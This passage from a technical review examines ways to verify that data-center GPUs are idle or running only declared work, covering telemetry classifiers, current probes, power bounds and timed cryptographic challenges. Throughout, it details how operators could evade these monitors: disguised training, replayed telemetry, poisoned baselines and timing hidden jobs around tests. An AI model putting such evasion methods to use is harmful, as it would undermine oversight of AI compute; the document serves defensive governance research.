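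The readings help less if the operator declares the chips as loaded and waiting for customers. Like the Kempner dashboard's thresholds, the limits for execution-idle allow light work to be counted as no work, and readings taken once a second can miss short bursts. Lei and colleagues used the limits to sort their data and did not test them on chips whose true state they knew. Neither study shows that telemetry can distinguish a waiting chip from one doing light work as well as it distinguishes ordinary training from inference.

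### What hiding costs the operator

Rahman and Tajdari found that hiding work can raise the host's power use. On a desktop computer with a consumer GPU, they compared NVML's power readings with those of a smart plug at the wall. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the rest of the computer drew 68 to 80 watts. Under four of the disguise families it drew 180 to 230 watts, because the disguises kept the host's processor busy. A meter at the wall registers this extra power, which NVML doesn't measure.

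They did not measure how much the disguises slowed training, although they conclude that the cost would make hiding uneconomic at frontier scale. In a study that used a current probe outside the chip, Gargiulo and Kulp found that four disguises cut training speed on an H200 by 28 to 69 percent compared with ordinary fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). If the same losses applied to the 4,000 supposedly idle chips, they would still train as fast as roughly 1,200 to 2,900 undisguised ones. A company might well decide that this isn't worth the trouble, but according to the blog post on white-box evasion, an actor with other motives can accept slower training.

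Rahman and Tajdari also argue that no disguise can remove the limit that energy sets on secret training. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text uses about three times as much energy as running the model on it. A given amount of power therefore allows only so much secret training, but power readings don't reveal the training by themselves, because the verifier can't tell from them how much text the chip processed. A chip that processed three times as much text for customers would use about the same energy.

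### When the operator can change the readings

All these results depend on the readings reaching the monitor unaltered. The evaders in the study changed the work on the chip but did not tamper with the readings NVML returned.

How far a monitor can trust the counters depends on who is hiding the work. A customer who rents GPUs from a cloud company usually controls only its own programs, so the company can read the counters itself. An operator who owns the chips also controls the driver. Rahman and Tajdari say that the chips would then need additional hardware protections. These would give the monitor signed readings by a route the operator can't tamper with, and let the monitor prove that its own software is the approved version.

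Without these protections, the operator doesn't need to disguise a hidden job. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the operator could record the telemetry of a permitted job and replay it while the hidden job runs. Retraining the classifier would not help, because it would be receiving genuine telemetry from the permitted job.

Rahman acknowledges the problem in a project description on Manifund, a website for funding research and charitable projects. He writes that an evader could insert false readings by exploiting weaknesses in Nvidia's software libraries or, more generally, in any operating system that runs alongside the AI work. The planned follow-up uses separate sensors on a set of six RTX 3090s, an older consumer card. The parts list includes a current probe, magnetic and temperature sensors, a thermal camera and microphones, and comes to about $13,000, most of it for the computers.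 An operator could not falsify these sensors' readings by changing the driver. But classifiers trained on one consumer card often failed on data-center chips in the original study, so the new results would need checking on the hardware an agreement would cover.

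## Outside measurements as a check on the chip's report

An operator who owns the machine can falsify a chip's readings before they reach the verifier. The verifier can check those readings by clamping its own sensor to the chip's power cable and recording the current, because nothing the operator installs on the host can alter that recording. If the readings indicate that the chip is idle while its supply current rises and falls as it does under load, the verifier has good reason to think the readings are wrong.

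The operator could still tamper with the sensor, so the verifier has to protect it. Gargiulo and Kulp think protecting it would probably require continuous on-site monitoring. The operator could also disguise the chip's work, though this usually takes far more resources than falsifying a reading.

### Recognizing training from its current

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski probe, a coil that picks up the magnetic field of a changing current, around the auxiliary power cables of one H200. They made 930 five-second recordings at about ten million samples a second. These covered 17 language models, each doing inference and three forms of training, and 25 kinds of non-AI activity. A random forest sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work, much as Rahman and Tajdari's did with telemetry. On language models left out of its training data, it was right 97 percent of the time.

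Training is recognizable mainly by its last step, the weight update, when the current briefly dips because memory speed limits this step more than arithmetic does. Nearly all of the useful signal lies below 20 kilohertz, and cutting the sampling rate 256-fold lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points, so a verifier could probably use much slower equipment.

The researchers also recorded training disguised in four ways. They trained the forest on three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It detected at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises, but between 48 and 88 percent under diluted LoRA, the mix of inference and small LoRA updates that also worked best against Rahman and Tajdari's classifier. An extra rule that looks for the dip in current raised the detection rate for diluted LoRA to at least 98 percent. But Gargiulo and Kulp wrote the rule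 with this disguise in mind and did not test it against an operator who also tries to hide the dip.

The 97 percent figure provides little information about idle chips, because idling was just one of the 25 non-AI activities. The recordings show that an idle H200 has a recognizable current, with high-frequency noise and a tone at 500 kilohertz. However, the coil responds only to changes in current, so it can't measure how many watts the chip draws. To check the power figure that NVML reports, the verifier would need a meter that also measures steady current and voltage.

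### A detector that has seen only declared work

Gargiulo and Kulp's random forest needs examples of AI training workloads and, ideally, of every way to disguise them. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tests Scher and Thiergart's alternative of comparing the chip's measurements with a baseline from approved work.

Kimpson used the same kind of probe to record 23.4 hours of current on one H200 NVL. The declared work was idling and the two phases of inference: prefill, in which the model reads a prompt, and decode, in which it writes the answer. Kimpson fitted an isolation forest to recordings of these three activities, but not to any recordings of model training. An isolation forest repeatedly splits data at random and gives a high score to anything it can separate from the rest in a few splits.

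Kimpson used further recordings of decode and idling to set the threshold for a suspicious score, choosing a level that 5 percent of the five-second windows in those recordings would exceed. A new window starts every second, and the monitor raises an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows are above the threshold.

In the main test, Kimpson hid bursts of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, inside declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 complete episodes, but in 47 of them an alarm was already on when the training began, so those detections are weaker evidence that the monitor works. Among the episodes that set off a new alarm, the median delay was 3.0 seconds. The monitor raised no alarms in about half an hour of honest decode and one alarm in 8.35 hours of idling.

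In separate recordings, the detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows for each of five kinds of disguise. The hardest case was training that ran beside inference as a second program, with neither program throttled. Its lowest score was 0.658, just above the threshold of 0.629.

Kimpson also rebuilt two versions of the Gargiulo and Kulp forest and tested them on these recordings. The version trained on disguises caught all three runs in which training shared the chip with inference, but it also labeled every prefill window as training. The version trained without disguises mislabeled only 2.4 percent of prefill windows but completely missed the hardest shared run. These errors are a reason to record the declared work on the chip that the verifier will monitor, although the comparison isn't clean because the two studies used different equipment settings and workloads.

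The 188 detections show that the method can work, but the test was easy in several ways. Every AI workload used a single model with 168 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on a single GPU. A commercial operator would have many models and much more varied traffic to declare. The disguises also did not include diluted LoRA and were not adapted to the detector, although an operator with white-box access would adapt theirs.

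### What the recordings show about idleness

In Kimpson's recordings, idling was less stable than decode. The detector flagged 0.1 percent of idle windows on one day and 9 percent on the next.

Part of the 9 percent comes from how Kimpson set the threshold. Those idle windows made up half of the recordings used to set it, and they scored higher than decode, so nearly all of the 5 percent above the threshold were idle. But if idling had looked the same on both days, the detector would have flagged about 9 percent of the idle windows on the other day too.

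The equipment may be partly responsible. Kimpson's digitizer had no filter to remove frequencies too high for it to record properly, and such frequencies show up as false lower ones. This hardly matters during training, but the real signal during idling is so weak that the false part could be up to 13 times as strong. A filter might therefore make idle recordings more consistent, though Kimpson didn't test one. Until someone does, one alarm in 8.35 hours is an unreliable basis for predicting alarms over thousands of chips.

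An alarm from this detector means that the chip did something unlike the declared work, which need not have been training. When Kimpson ran undeclared non-AI programs, the detector was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time. An alarm on one of the 6,000 working chips would therefore be a reason to investigate, and the cause might be a harmless program that the operator forgot to declare. For the 4,000 chips declared idle, the type of work matters much less, because any work contradicts the declaration.

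But the verifier couldn't use Kimpson's detector unmodified on those 4,000 chips. The detector accepts decode and prefill as well as idling, so it wouldn't flag a supposedly idle chip that was secretly serving customers. The verifier would need a detector fitted only to idling. This looks feasible, because a version fitted only to decode flagged every idle window, which suggests that decode and idling are easy to tell apart.

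### Reference recordings and known test cases

The detector's reference consists of the recordings of declared work used to train it and those used to set its threshold. Mistakes in the reference can make the detector fail, either obviously or without anyone noticing.

A loud failure occurs when the reference leaves out something the operator has declared. When idling was missing from both parts, Kimpson's monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the idle time. The monitor is useless in that state, but the verifier can see that something is wrong.

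The monitor can fail silently if the recordings used to set its threshold include an activity that the detector never learned. For example, if declared work scores up to 5 and hidden training scores 8, a threshold just above 5 separates them. Including an unlearned activity that scores 9 raises the threshold to about 9, and hidden training then passes below it. Declared work does too, so the monitor raises no alarms and seems to be working well. In one of Kimpson's tests, the unlearned activity was idling, and the monitor missed all 188 training episodes while raising no alarm on declared work.

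An operator could cause this failure on purpose by training while the verifier makes the reference recordings. Adding 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to the 340 windows used to set the threshold was enough to hide the hardest shared run. Training during the other part of the reference recordings also works, because the detector then learns to treat training as normal. Once training made up 7 percent of that part, the detector missed ordinary full fine-tuning altogether.

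The verifier therefore has to control what the chip does during the recordings. This may be easier for idling than for inference, since an inspector could record a chip before the operator loads any program on it. The recordings should also cover several days, because small references that Kimpson built from single decode runs flagged an average of 29 percent of decode recorded on other days.

Even then, the absence of an alarm proves little unless the verifier also tests the detector on work that should set one off. The working detector flagged all ordinary training, while the one that idling had blinded flagged 0.17 percent, so a single test would have exposed it. But ordinary training is an easy test. After the 90 seconds of contamination, the detector still flagged more than 99 percent of ordinary training but missed the shared run entirely. A useful test case has to resemble the declared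 work about as closely as really disguised work would. For an idle chip, that probably means a light or intermittent job rather than a full training run.

### How much work a power reading can rule out

A verifier could use a chip's energy consumption to set an upper limit on how much work it is doing, rather than to identify the kind of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how tight that limit is when the operator is trying to cheat.

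The difficulty is that the energy per operation isn't fixed. On an A100, the most expensive operations they measured (32-bit arithmetic on data chosen to flip as many bits as possible) used about 25 times as much energy as the cheapest (8-bit arithmetic on zeros). The operator can do its declared work cheaply, let the verifier assume that it was expensive, and spend the difference on something else. The most hidden work that the energy allows, as a share of the chip's capacity, is

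*h* × (*r*high − *r*low) / *r*hidden + Δ*P* / (*r*hidden × *F*)

Here *h* is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, *r*high and *r*low are the most and least energy that one declared operation might take, and *r*hidden is the least energy that a hidden operation takes. The chip's idle power is uncertain by Δ*P*, and its peak speed is *F*. Hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

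For a chip declared idle, *h* is zero and only the second term remains. One A100 drew between 62.9 and 96.2 watts while idle, depending on whether a program was loaded and what the chip had just been doing. With an allowance for meter error, Δ*P* is 41.2 watts. At 0.51 trillionths of a joule per operation, that is enough power for hidden work equal to about 26 percent of the chip's 16-bit capacity. If all 4,000 chips behaved like this one, the hidden work could match about 1,000 chips at full speed.

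That is too pessimistic for useful work, because the operations that used the least energy were multiplications of zeros. Kimpson and colleagues also measured layers of a real language model, which used at least 2.53 trillionths of a joule per operation. With that figure, the hidden share falls to about 5 percent, or roughly 200 of the 4,000 chips. It could fall further for chips that have been idle for days, since the 96.2-watt reading came right after a heavy job and the power soon dropped. So a power meter limits how much work a supposedly idle chip can do, but can't rule it out entirely.

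The limit is much looser for busy chips. Even if the verifier can confirm the number format of the declared work, the formula allows hidden work of up to 1.16 times the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because an A100 can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Real schedules may never reach this worst case, but Kimpson and colleagues built one that hid work equal to 41 percent of capacity while keeping total energy consistent with the declared work.

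The worst case drops to 5.9 percent only if the verifier can re-run the declared work and observe the chip's clock speed and memory use. The verifier must also assume that the hidden work resembles the language-model layers the researchers measured, and that the chip never cools to its lowest idle power. The verifier does not yet have a trustworthy way to observe the clock, and without one, re-running the work barely helps. The researchers also took their energy readings from the A100's own counter. A meter on the supply cable would include conversion losses and cooling, which would probably loosen the limits.

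### The rhythm of training at the building's meter

During large training runs, the power draw of the whole facility also rises and falls about once a second, because the chips repeatedly compute together and then exchange results. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) describe a detector that tracks this cycle even as it speeds up or slows down. In simulations, it caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. It needs only two power readings a second.

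The best disguise varied how much work the chips did between exchanges. It hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute recordings, but over a full day the detector still caught 87 percent of the runs. In an experiment with a small model, this disguise required 93 percent more computing to reach the same result.

The detector responds to any regular rhythm. In further simulations, it classified inference requests sent at regular intervals as training every time, and it did the same with a chip's own power-management cycle. Kimpson and colleagues saw that cycle on a real A100 when the load varied but not when the chip was idle, so it shouldn't cause false alarms in a building full of idle chips. A large enough battery between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm, and the verifier would then need a meter on the chips' side of the battery. All the detection rates come from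 simulated power data, and the researchers had no measurements from a real multi-GPU facility to check them against.

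## The theory of timed challenges

Telemetry and outside meters record whatever the chip is doing. In a timed challenge, the verifier instead gives the chip a task and calculates how much capacity the task leaves for other work. The simplest timed challenge comes from the research note that treats idleness as an empty computation.

### Filling the memory

At the start of the period being checked, the verifier sends the chip enough random data to fill 99 percent of its memory. At the end, the verifier asks for the data back. The chip cannot compress random data, so if it has no other storage and returns every bit, it had only the remaining 1 percent of its memory free for other work during that period.

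One theoretical loophole is that a program can borrow memory that already holds data, as long as it restores every bit afterwards. Computer scientists call this catalytic space, and the note's author thinks it is probably of little use to a cheater. A more serious problem is that the operator could copy the random data to the server's disk, use the chip for something else, and copy the data back before the verifier asks for it.

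A second version of the test therefore adds a time limit. It also replaces the random data with a short seed:

1. The verifier sends a seed of 100 random bits. The chip expands it, using a deliberately slow function, into a block that fills 99 percent of its memory.
2. The verifier sends another 100 random bits. The chip expands these into a string as long as the block, using a fast hash function (a function that turns any input into a random-looking output of fixed length).
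3. The chip compares the block with the string, counts the positions where both contain a 1, and replies whether the count is odd or even.
4. The verifier reports a violation if the reply is wrong or takes more than twice as long as an honest chip needs. Otherwise it repeats steps 2 and 3 with new random bits.

For example, if the block is 1011 and the string is 0110, both have a 1 only in the third position, so the count is one and the reply is "odd".

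Any bit of the block can change the reply, so a chip that has discarded part of the block has to recover it or guess the reply. A guess is right half the time, but the chance of twenty correct guesses in a row is about one in a million. The questions also follow each other without a break, so the chip should have no memory or time left for other work.

The argument for this is only a sketch. The author calls the protocol "very brittle" and warns more generally about major errors in the note. The author also doubts that the problem needs a software solution, since two rival states could put their chips in a data center in Greenland and have an American and a Chinese technician set up each chip together.

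Checking the replies takes work too. The verifier needs the same block to know the right answer, and each of the 4,000 supposedly idle chips needs its own seed, or one chip could answer for the rest. The verifier can do these calculations later or ask the chip for a cryptographic proof that the reply is correct.

### What an H100's speeds allow

The note gives rough figures for an H100, mostly rounded to powers of ten. The chip has about 100 gigabytes of memory, which its compute units can read at about 3,200 gigabytes per second. Data arrives from the disk at about 10 gigabytes per second and from the verifier at about 0.1 gigabytes per second.

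At that last speed, sending 99 gigabytes of random data takes about 16 minutes and returning it takes another 16, so the timed version uses a seed.

Reading the whole block inside the chip takes about 32 milliseconds. If an honest chip had to do nothing else, the time limit would be 64 milliseconds. An operator who had moved 1 gigabyte of the block to disk would need 100 milliseconds to bring it back and would miss that limit.

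But the limit is a multiple of the honest answering time, so a slower honest answer also gives a cheater more time. The amount of data that the operator can keep on disk is roughly the time limit multiplied by the disk's speed:

| Honest answering time | Time limit | Data the operator can fetch from disk in time |
|---|---|---|
| 32 milliseconds | 64 milliseconds | 0.64 GB |
| 100 milliseconds | 200 milliseconds | 2 GB |
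| 1 second | 2 seconds | 20 GB |
| 5 seconds | 10 seconds | 100 GB (the whole block) |

The honest answer probably takes much longer than 32 milliseconds, because the chip also has to expand the second seed. The note uses SHA-256, a standard hash function that outputs 32 bytes, so a 99-gigabyte string requires about 3.1 billion hashes. Each hash takes at least a thousand simple operations. At the note's figure of about a trillion operations per second for the CUDA cores, the expansion takes roughly 3 seconds, which is long enough for the operator to keep 60 gigabytes on disk. The note understates the number of CUDA cores, but even a chip ten times as fast would leave room for about 6 gigabytes of hidden data. The operator could hide more by using the host's main memory, which can usually supply data faster than a disk.

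The verifier could set a tighter limit, though it would then wrongly flag more chips that were only briefly slow. It could also choose a challenge that the GPU completes faster. The author suggests replacing the odd-or-even count with a matrix multiplication, which would use the tensor cores. This would also make it harder for the operator to offload part of the calculation to the host's processor, a weakness the author calls "fairly dicey". The author leaves open whether either version would work with an H100's real speeds.

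Rebuilding the block must also take longer than the time limit. If the limit is 64 milliseconds, rebuilding 1 gigabyte has to take longer than that, so filling the memory takes at least 6 seconds, which is no great burden. With a limit of 6 seconds, however, filling it would take about 10 minutes.

The note also sketches a version for chips with declared work. The verifier fills the memory with scrambled data and supplies a program that unscrambles a small piece, runs one step of the permitted computation, and scrambles the result again. The operator can run this program but can't read the scrambling key inside it, so they can't use the memory for anything else. Hiding the key requires a form of cryptography called obfuscation, which would slow the computation enormously. The scheme's security is also only a conjecture, so it doesn't yet help with the 6,000 working chips.

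### Three kinds of computing puzzle

The memory test mainly shows that the chip's memory is full. To test whether its compute units are free, Monfared and colleagues adapt three other kinds of puzzles from cryptography and numerical computing.

In a proof of work, the chip searches for an input whose hash falls below a target number. The best known method is to try inputs until one works, and a GPU can try thousands at once. The verifier can check the answer by computing a single hash. A lower target makes the search longer on average, but the time for any one search varies randomly.

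Ordinary hashing uses little memory, so Monfared and colleagues use Argon2, a hash function that needs a set amount of memory for each attempt. Blocki and Smearsoll (2025) caution in *Memory-Hard Proofs of Work* that earlier attempts at memory-hard puzzles lacked a formal security proof and were open to attack, and they offer a construction with such a proof.

A verifiable delay function consists of steps that have to run in sequence. The chip might square a large number, keep the remainder after division by a fixed number, then square that remainder, repeating this a million times. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so extra cores don't shorten the chain. The solving time is therefore predictable and proportional to the number of steps. The chip returns a short proof with the result, so the verifier doesn't have to repeat the chain. One chain occupies only a tiny part of a GPU,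 so the verifier has to send hundreds at once to test the whole chip. Even then, the chains run on the CUDA cores and leave the tensor cores free.

Matrix multiplication tests the tensor cores, and the amount of work is predictable. Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns takes about a trillion multiplications. To check the product, the verifier can use Freivalds' algorithm, which multiplies both the claimed product and the original matrices by a random list of numbers and compares the results. A wrong product passes each check at most half the time. Monfared and colleagues use five checks, so a wrong product passes all five at most 1 time in 32. The verifier does less than a hundredth of the chip's work.

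The difficulty is the time it takes to move the data. *SEDULity* (2025), a blockchain design that rewards useful computation, warns that downloading two matrices may take longer than multiplying them. At two bytes per entry, the two matrices above take up 400 megabytes. At the note's speeds, sending them takes 4 seconds and multiplying them takes about 20 milliseconds. Monfared and colleagues avoid this delay by having the chip generate the matrices from a seed.

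The chip still has to send the verifier the full product of the two matrices. The verifier can't save time by asking only for the product multiplied by a random vector, because the chip could calculate that without multiplying the two matrices together. But the chip could send a hash of the product before the deadline and the product itself afterwards. The hash would prevent the operator from changing the answer in between, and the slow transfer would not count towards the time limit.

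### How many solutions the verifier needs

The time a chip takes to solve a proof of work depends heavily on luck, because each attempt has the same chance of success, however many have failed. A chip that has searched for a minute without success is no closer to a solution than when it started. Solving times therefore follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean.

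A verifier can infer very little about whether a chip is busy from how long it takes to answer one challenge. Suppose an idle chip needs 10 seconds on average, and a hidden job that takes half its capacity raises the average to 20. The idle chip will still take more than 20 seconds about 14 percent of the time, and the half-busy chip will finish within 10 seconds about 39 percent of the time.

The verifier can average over many solutions. After *n* of them, the relative standard error of the average is 1/√*n*, and 95 percent of averages fall within about 1.96 times that error. To estimate the rate to within 10 percent, the verifier needs

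1.96 / √*n* = 0.1, so *n* = (1.96 / 0.1)² ≈ 384

At 10 seconds each, 384 solutions take 64 minutes. The verifier can collect the same number in less time by making the puzzles easier, until network delays exceed the solving time. Reducing the error to 5 percent requires about 1,540 solutions, and reducing it to 1 percent requires about 38,400.

Monfared and colleagues propose that the verifier average the solving times and accept the chip if the average is no longer than the minimum required rate implies. But an honest chip working at exactly the required rate would fail this test nearly half the time by chance, so the verifier has to allow a margin. With 384 solutions and a 10 percent margin, about 2.5 percent of honest chips would still fail, or about 100 of the 4,000 in every round.

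An operator might try to stay within the margin by diverting only 5 percent of each chip's capacity, which across 4,000 chips equals the capacity of 200. The verifier could respond by pooling results from all the chips. At 384 solutions per chip, it would have about 1.5 million solutions, enough to measure the average rate to within about 0.2 percent. This works only if the verifier knows, to the same precision, how fast chips of that model run when no capacity is diverted.

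The time needed to compute a verifiable delay function or a matrix multiplication depends far less on luck, so a verifier can learn as much from a few answers as it otherwise would from hundreds. The remaining variation comes from the chip and the network, and the verifier has to measure it because it can't be calculated in advance.

### When to send a surprise test

A chip that responds to challenges continuously is fully occupied, so it uses power and earns nothing just to show that it is otherwise idle. Sending challenges at random times costs much less. In Monfared and colleagues' version, a block of data stays in VRAM between challenges, and the verifier waits a random time before each new one, uniformly distributed between 0 and 120 seconds, so the average wait is 60 seconds.

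Suppose the operator uses a chip secretly for 30 seconds, and that any test during this time exposes the use. If the 30 seconds start at a random moment, the chance that they include a test is

(1/60) × ∫₀³⁰ (1 − *x*/120) d*x* = 26.25/60 ≈ 44%

The expression in brackets is the probability that a wait lasts longer than *x* seconds. Dividing it by the average wait gives the distribution of the time from a random moment to the next test.

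But the operator can choose when to start. The chip answers the tests, so the operator knows when each one ends and can begin immediately afterwards. The next test then has a 30/120, or 25 percent, chance of arriving within 30 seconds, because it does so only if the verifier has drawn a wait shorter than that.

An exponential distribution of waiting times removes this advantage. With the same average of 60 seconds, the chance of a test in any 30-second period is 1 − *e*^(−30/60), or about 39 percent, regardless of how long ago the last test ended. Monfared and colleagues considered this alternative and found "no practical advantage" over uniform waiting times. That seems wrong if the operator is trying to cheat, because uniform waiting is clearly worse against an operator who watches the tests, though it is slightly better against hidden use at random moments.

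The difference grows when the operator repeats the trick. If it uses the chip for 30 seconds after each of ten tests, it escapes detection about 5.6 percent of the time under uniform waiting and about 0.7 percent under exponential waiting. Under exponential waiting, about one gap in seven lasts more than two minutes, but the operator can't tell in advance which ones will, so it can't plan to use them.

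All these odds assume that a test catches any use it interrupts. An operator who could restore the block within the time limit would pass every test, no matter how well the verifier timed the tests.

### Where these tests come from

Timed challenges are older than AI governance. Engineers used them in software-based attestation, a method developed for small devices without secure hardware, such as sensors. In SWATT, an early protocol of this kind, the device must compute a checksum of its memory within a set time. If malicious software has altered the memory, the device takes noticeably longer to produce the right answer.

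*SAGE* (2022) applies the method to GPUs. The verifier sends the GPU a small program that calculates a checksum over its own code. An attacker could run an altered program and calculate the checksum over a clean copy kept elsewhere in memory. To slow this attack down, the program reads its code in a pseudo-random order, which forces the attacker to check every read.

The main objection to software-based attestation is that the device might have help, such as a faster computer that could calculate the answer and pass it on. According to *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024), every earlier protocol with a formal security proof assumed that the device was cut off from such helpers. The paper's own protocol relaxes that assumption. A short enough deadline can rule out a distant helper, but in a data center the helper might be an identical GPU in the same server.

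A proof of secure erasure shows that a device has overwritten its whole memory, usually to remove malicious software. The memory-filling test is closely related. In either test, an operator can cheat by discarding some of the data and recalculating it when the verifier asks for it. samdorey's *Memory Wipes* describes a way to prevent this on AI servers, using a graph in which the value for each memory location is a hash of several earlier values. The chip keeps only values that take many hashes to recalculate. A processor that computes 40.9 million hashes per second can compute 40,900 before a 1-millisecond deadline, but the graph ensures that recovering a missing value takes at least 65,536.

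In this scheme, the verifier asks for the values at random memory locations. An operator who has discarded 1 percent of the values has a 99 percent chance of passing a single question, so the verifier needs about 300 questions for a 95 percent chance of catching the operator. A single value is also small enough that the operator might fetch it from another device in time, so the server has to fill all its memory and disks at once, leaving no room for a spare copy. The note's test instead asks about the whole block, so the amount of data makes it hard to fetch a copy in time.

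In a proof of space, a participant shows that it has set aside storage rather than computing power. The idea comes from blockchain research. A cheater can store less data and recalculate the rest when challenged, so these proofs usually use a graph in which recovering any missing value takes a long calculation. But a proof of space doesn't establish *which* storage the participant used. For a GPU, only the speed of the answer shows whether the data was in VRAM or on a disk.

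Cankaya gives these methods a minor role in a design for rival states. Repeated questions about memory are an optional addition to devices that record network traffic, and memory wipes are one of several defenses against hidden work.

### Getting the proof from useful work

The puzzles above waste the chip's capacity on calculations that have no other use. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor, who proposed proofs of work in 1992 as a defense against spam, wished that the calculation could serve some other purpose. On AI chips, the operator's own matrix multiplications are an obvious candidate for such a calculation.

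*Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein, 2025) describes a way to produce evidence of computation from a chip's normal work. The operator chooses two matrices from that work. The chip returns their product to the operator, and with a set probability the calculation also produces a certificate that the verifier accepts.

The operator must not be able to make its task easier by choosing convenient matrices, such as ones filled with zeros. The chip therefore adds random noise, *E* and *F*, which it derives from the verifier's seed and the two matrices, and calculates

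*C*′ = (*A* + *E*) × (*B* + *F*)

If the noise is completely random, multiplying the noisy matrices is as hard as multiplying two random matrices, whatever *A* and *B* contain. But the operator wants *A* × *B*, and removing the noise takes two more full multiplications. An honest operator would therefore do three times the work of a cheater who only wants certificates.

Komargodski and colleagues use simpler noise instead. They build *E* and *F* from thin matrices with *r* columns or rows, where *r* is much smaller than the size *n* of the full matrices. Removing such noise takes on the order of *n*² × *r* operations instead of *n*³. For *n* = 40,000, a size found in large language models, and *r* = 200, the noise adds roughly 2 percent to the work of the multiplication.

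If the noise is simple, a cheater can again avoid most of the work by setting *A* and *B* to zero, which leaves only the quick multiplication of *E* by *F*. The solution is to check the steps of the calculation as well as its result. The chip splits the matrices into small blocks, adds up the products of the blocks one at a time, and derives the certificate from these intermediate sums. Even when *A* and *B* are zero, the sums should be unpredictable, and the authors know of no shortcut for calculating all of them.

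The claim that there is no shortcut is a conjecture. It assumes that many related systems of random equations are hard to solve at once, which is not a standard cryptographic assumption. Marshall Ball and others made an earlier attempt at useful proofs of work, but withdrew their claims of usefulness because an honest participant had to do far more work than the useful task required. The scheme by Komargodski and colleagues avoids that problem in theory, since the extra work becomes a smaller share of the total as the matrices grow, but this doesn't show how much the extra work would slow a real GPU.

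The proposal is for a blockchain whose miners earn rewards from AI work. A verifier could also use it to collect evidence from the 6,000 working chips all day without stopping them for puzzles. The certificates arrive at random, like solutions to a proof of work, so the verifier would again need about 384 of them to estimate a chip's rate to within 10 percent.

However, a certificate proves only that the chip did the multiplications, not what they were for. A chip earns certificates at the same rate whether it is serving customers, secretly training a model or multiplying zeros. To connect the certificates to declared work, the verifier would need to check which matrices the chip multiplied, and the operator wants to keep these secret. A low rate of certificates is also hard to interpret, because inference for a few users at a time involves relatively little multiplication. An idle chip has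 no useful matrices to multiply, so the method does not help with the other 4,000.

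## Laboratory tests of timed challenges on GPUs

Monfared and colleagues at Worcester Polytechnic Institute and the University of Massachusetts Amherst tested timed challenges on real GPUs, using hash searches, delay chains (the step-by-step calculations of a verifiable delay function), matrix multiplications and a memory residency test. The chip often took much longer to answer when it was also running a language model. But nobody in these experiments tried to cheat, and the tests can't distinguish a declared chip from another chip of the same model.

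### How a round works

For the computing puzzles, the procedure is:

1. The verifier draws fresh random inputs, starts a timer and sends the chip a batch of puzzles.
2. The GPU solves the puzzles, combines the solutions into a single hash and returns it.
3. The verifier records the time, subtracts an allowance for network delay and checks the hash.
4. After a set number of rounds, the verifier averages the times and accepts the chip if the average is no longer than the required speed allows.

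The procedure as written leaves wrong answers out of the average, which creates a loophole. An operator could train a secret model during nine rounds out of ten while sending back random numbers, then use the whole chip to answer the tenth correctly. The average would cover only the tenth round and would look perfect. The verifier therefore has to count wrong and missing answers as failures, or at least limit how many it accepts.

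For hash searches, Monfared and colleagues derive a rule for how much extra time to allow for bad luck, given a chosen false alarm rate, and they recommend using at least about 20 solutions. With 20 solutions and a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the rule allows a total time 39 percent longer than expected. If diverting capacity slows the search in proportion, a chip with half its capacity diverted would fail about 93 percent of the time, but one with a tenth diverted would fail only about 13 percent of the time. In each round, about 200 of 4,000 honest chips would also fail. The researchers did not apply this rule to their own measurements.

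Software on the host timed the computing puzzles, and most of the published times cover only the calculation on the GPU. A verifier who distrusts the host would have to time the answers from outside, which adds network delay. That delay should hardly matter for puzzles that take several seconds.

### Puzzles beside a language model

The hash searches and delay chains ran on a T4, a small data-center GPU from 2018. In a test with 1,000 solutions, the hash search times followed the exponential distribution that theory predicts. The researchers then collected 300 solutions with no model running, 300 alongside TinyLlama (1.1 billion weights, about 2 gigabytes of memory) and 300 alongside Qwen2.5-7B (about 9 gigabytes). The search took longer with TinyLlama running, and longer still with Qwen. Because search times vary randomly, an average of 300 solutions is uncertain by about 11 percent, so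 this test could miss a small hidden job.

Delay chains gave much steadier times. With 256 chains of about a million steps each, the T4 took 5.216 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.018 seconds. Doubling the number of steps raised the average to 10.278 seconds, and doubling the steps again raised it to 20.359 seconds.

The table shows how language models affected the delay chains and the matrix puzzle, which ran on an H100.

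| Puzzle and chip | No model | TinyLlama (2 GB) | Qwen2.5-7B (9 GB) | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay chains, T4 | 5.13 s | 6.87 s (+34%) | 9.25 s (+80%) | Llama-2, 12 GB: 6.04 s (+18%) |
| Matrix puzzle, H100 | 2.26 s | 3.00 s (+33%) | 3.80 s (+68%) | Qwen2.5-72B, 48 GB: 4.69 s (+107%) |

The smallest slowdown on the T4, 0.9 seconds, is about 50 times the card's normal variation, so a single answer would be enough to reveal any of these models.

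Llama-2 used the most memory of the three models on the T4 but slowed the delay chains least. Monfared and colleagues explain that some models rely mainly on tensor cores and others on CUDA cores, depending on how they are programmed. Delay chains run on CUDA cores, so an operator could make a hidden job harder to detect with them by moving its arithmetic to the tensor cores. The verifier would need to send matrix puzzles as well to detect such a job.

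The experiments also leave out the cases that matter most for the 4,000 supposedly idle chips. All the models were running inference, not training. They kept running while the chip worked on the puzzle, whereas a cheating operator would pause the hidden job. The researchers also didn't compare several T4s or H100s with each other. If chips of the same type normally differ in speed by a few percent, a verifier who uses one baseline for all of them can't detect a job that takes up 2 percent of a chip, even if each chip's own times are steady.

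### What a matrix puzzle costs

The matrices in the H100 test had 32,768 rows and columns. Multiplying two of them takes 2 × 32,768³, or about 7 × 10¹³, operations. An H100's tensor cores can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, so each multiplication takes at least 70 milliseconds.

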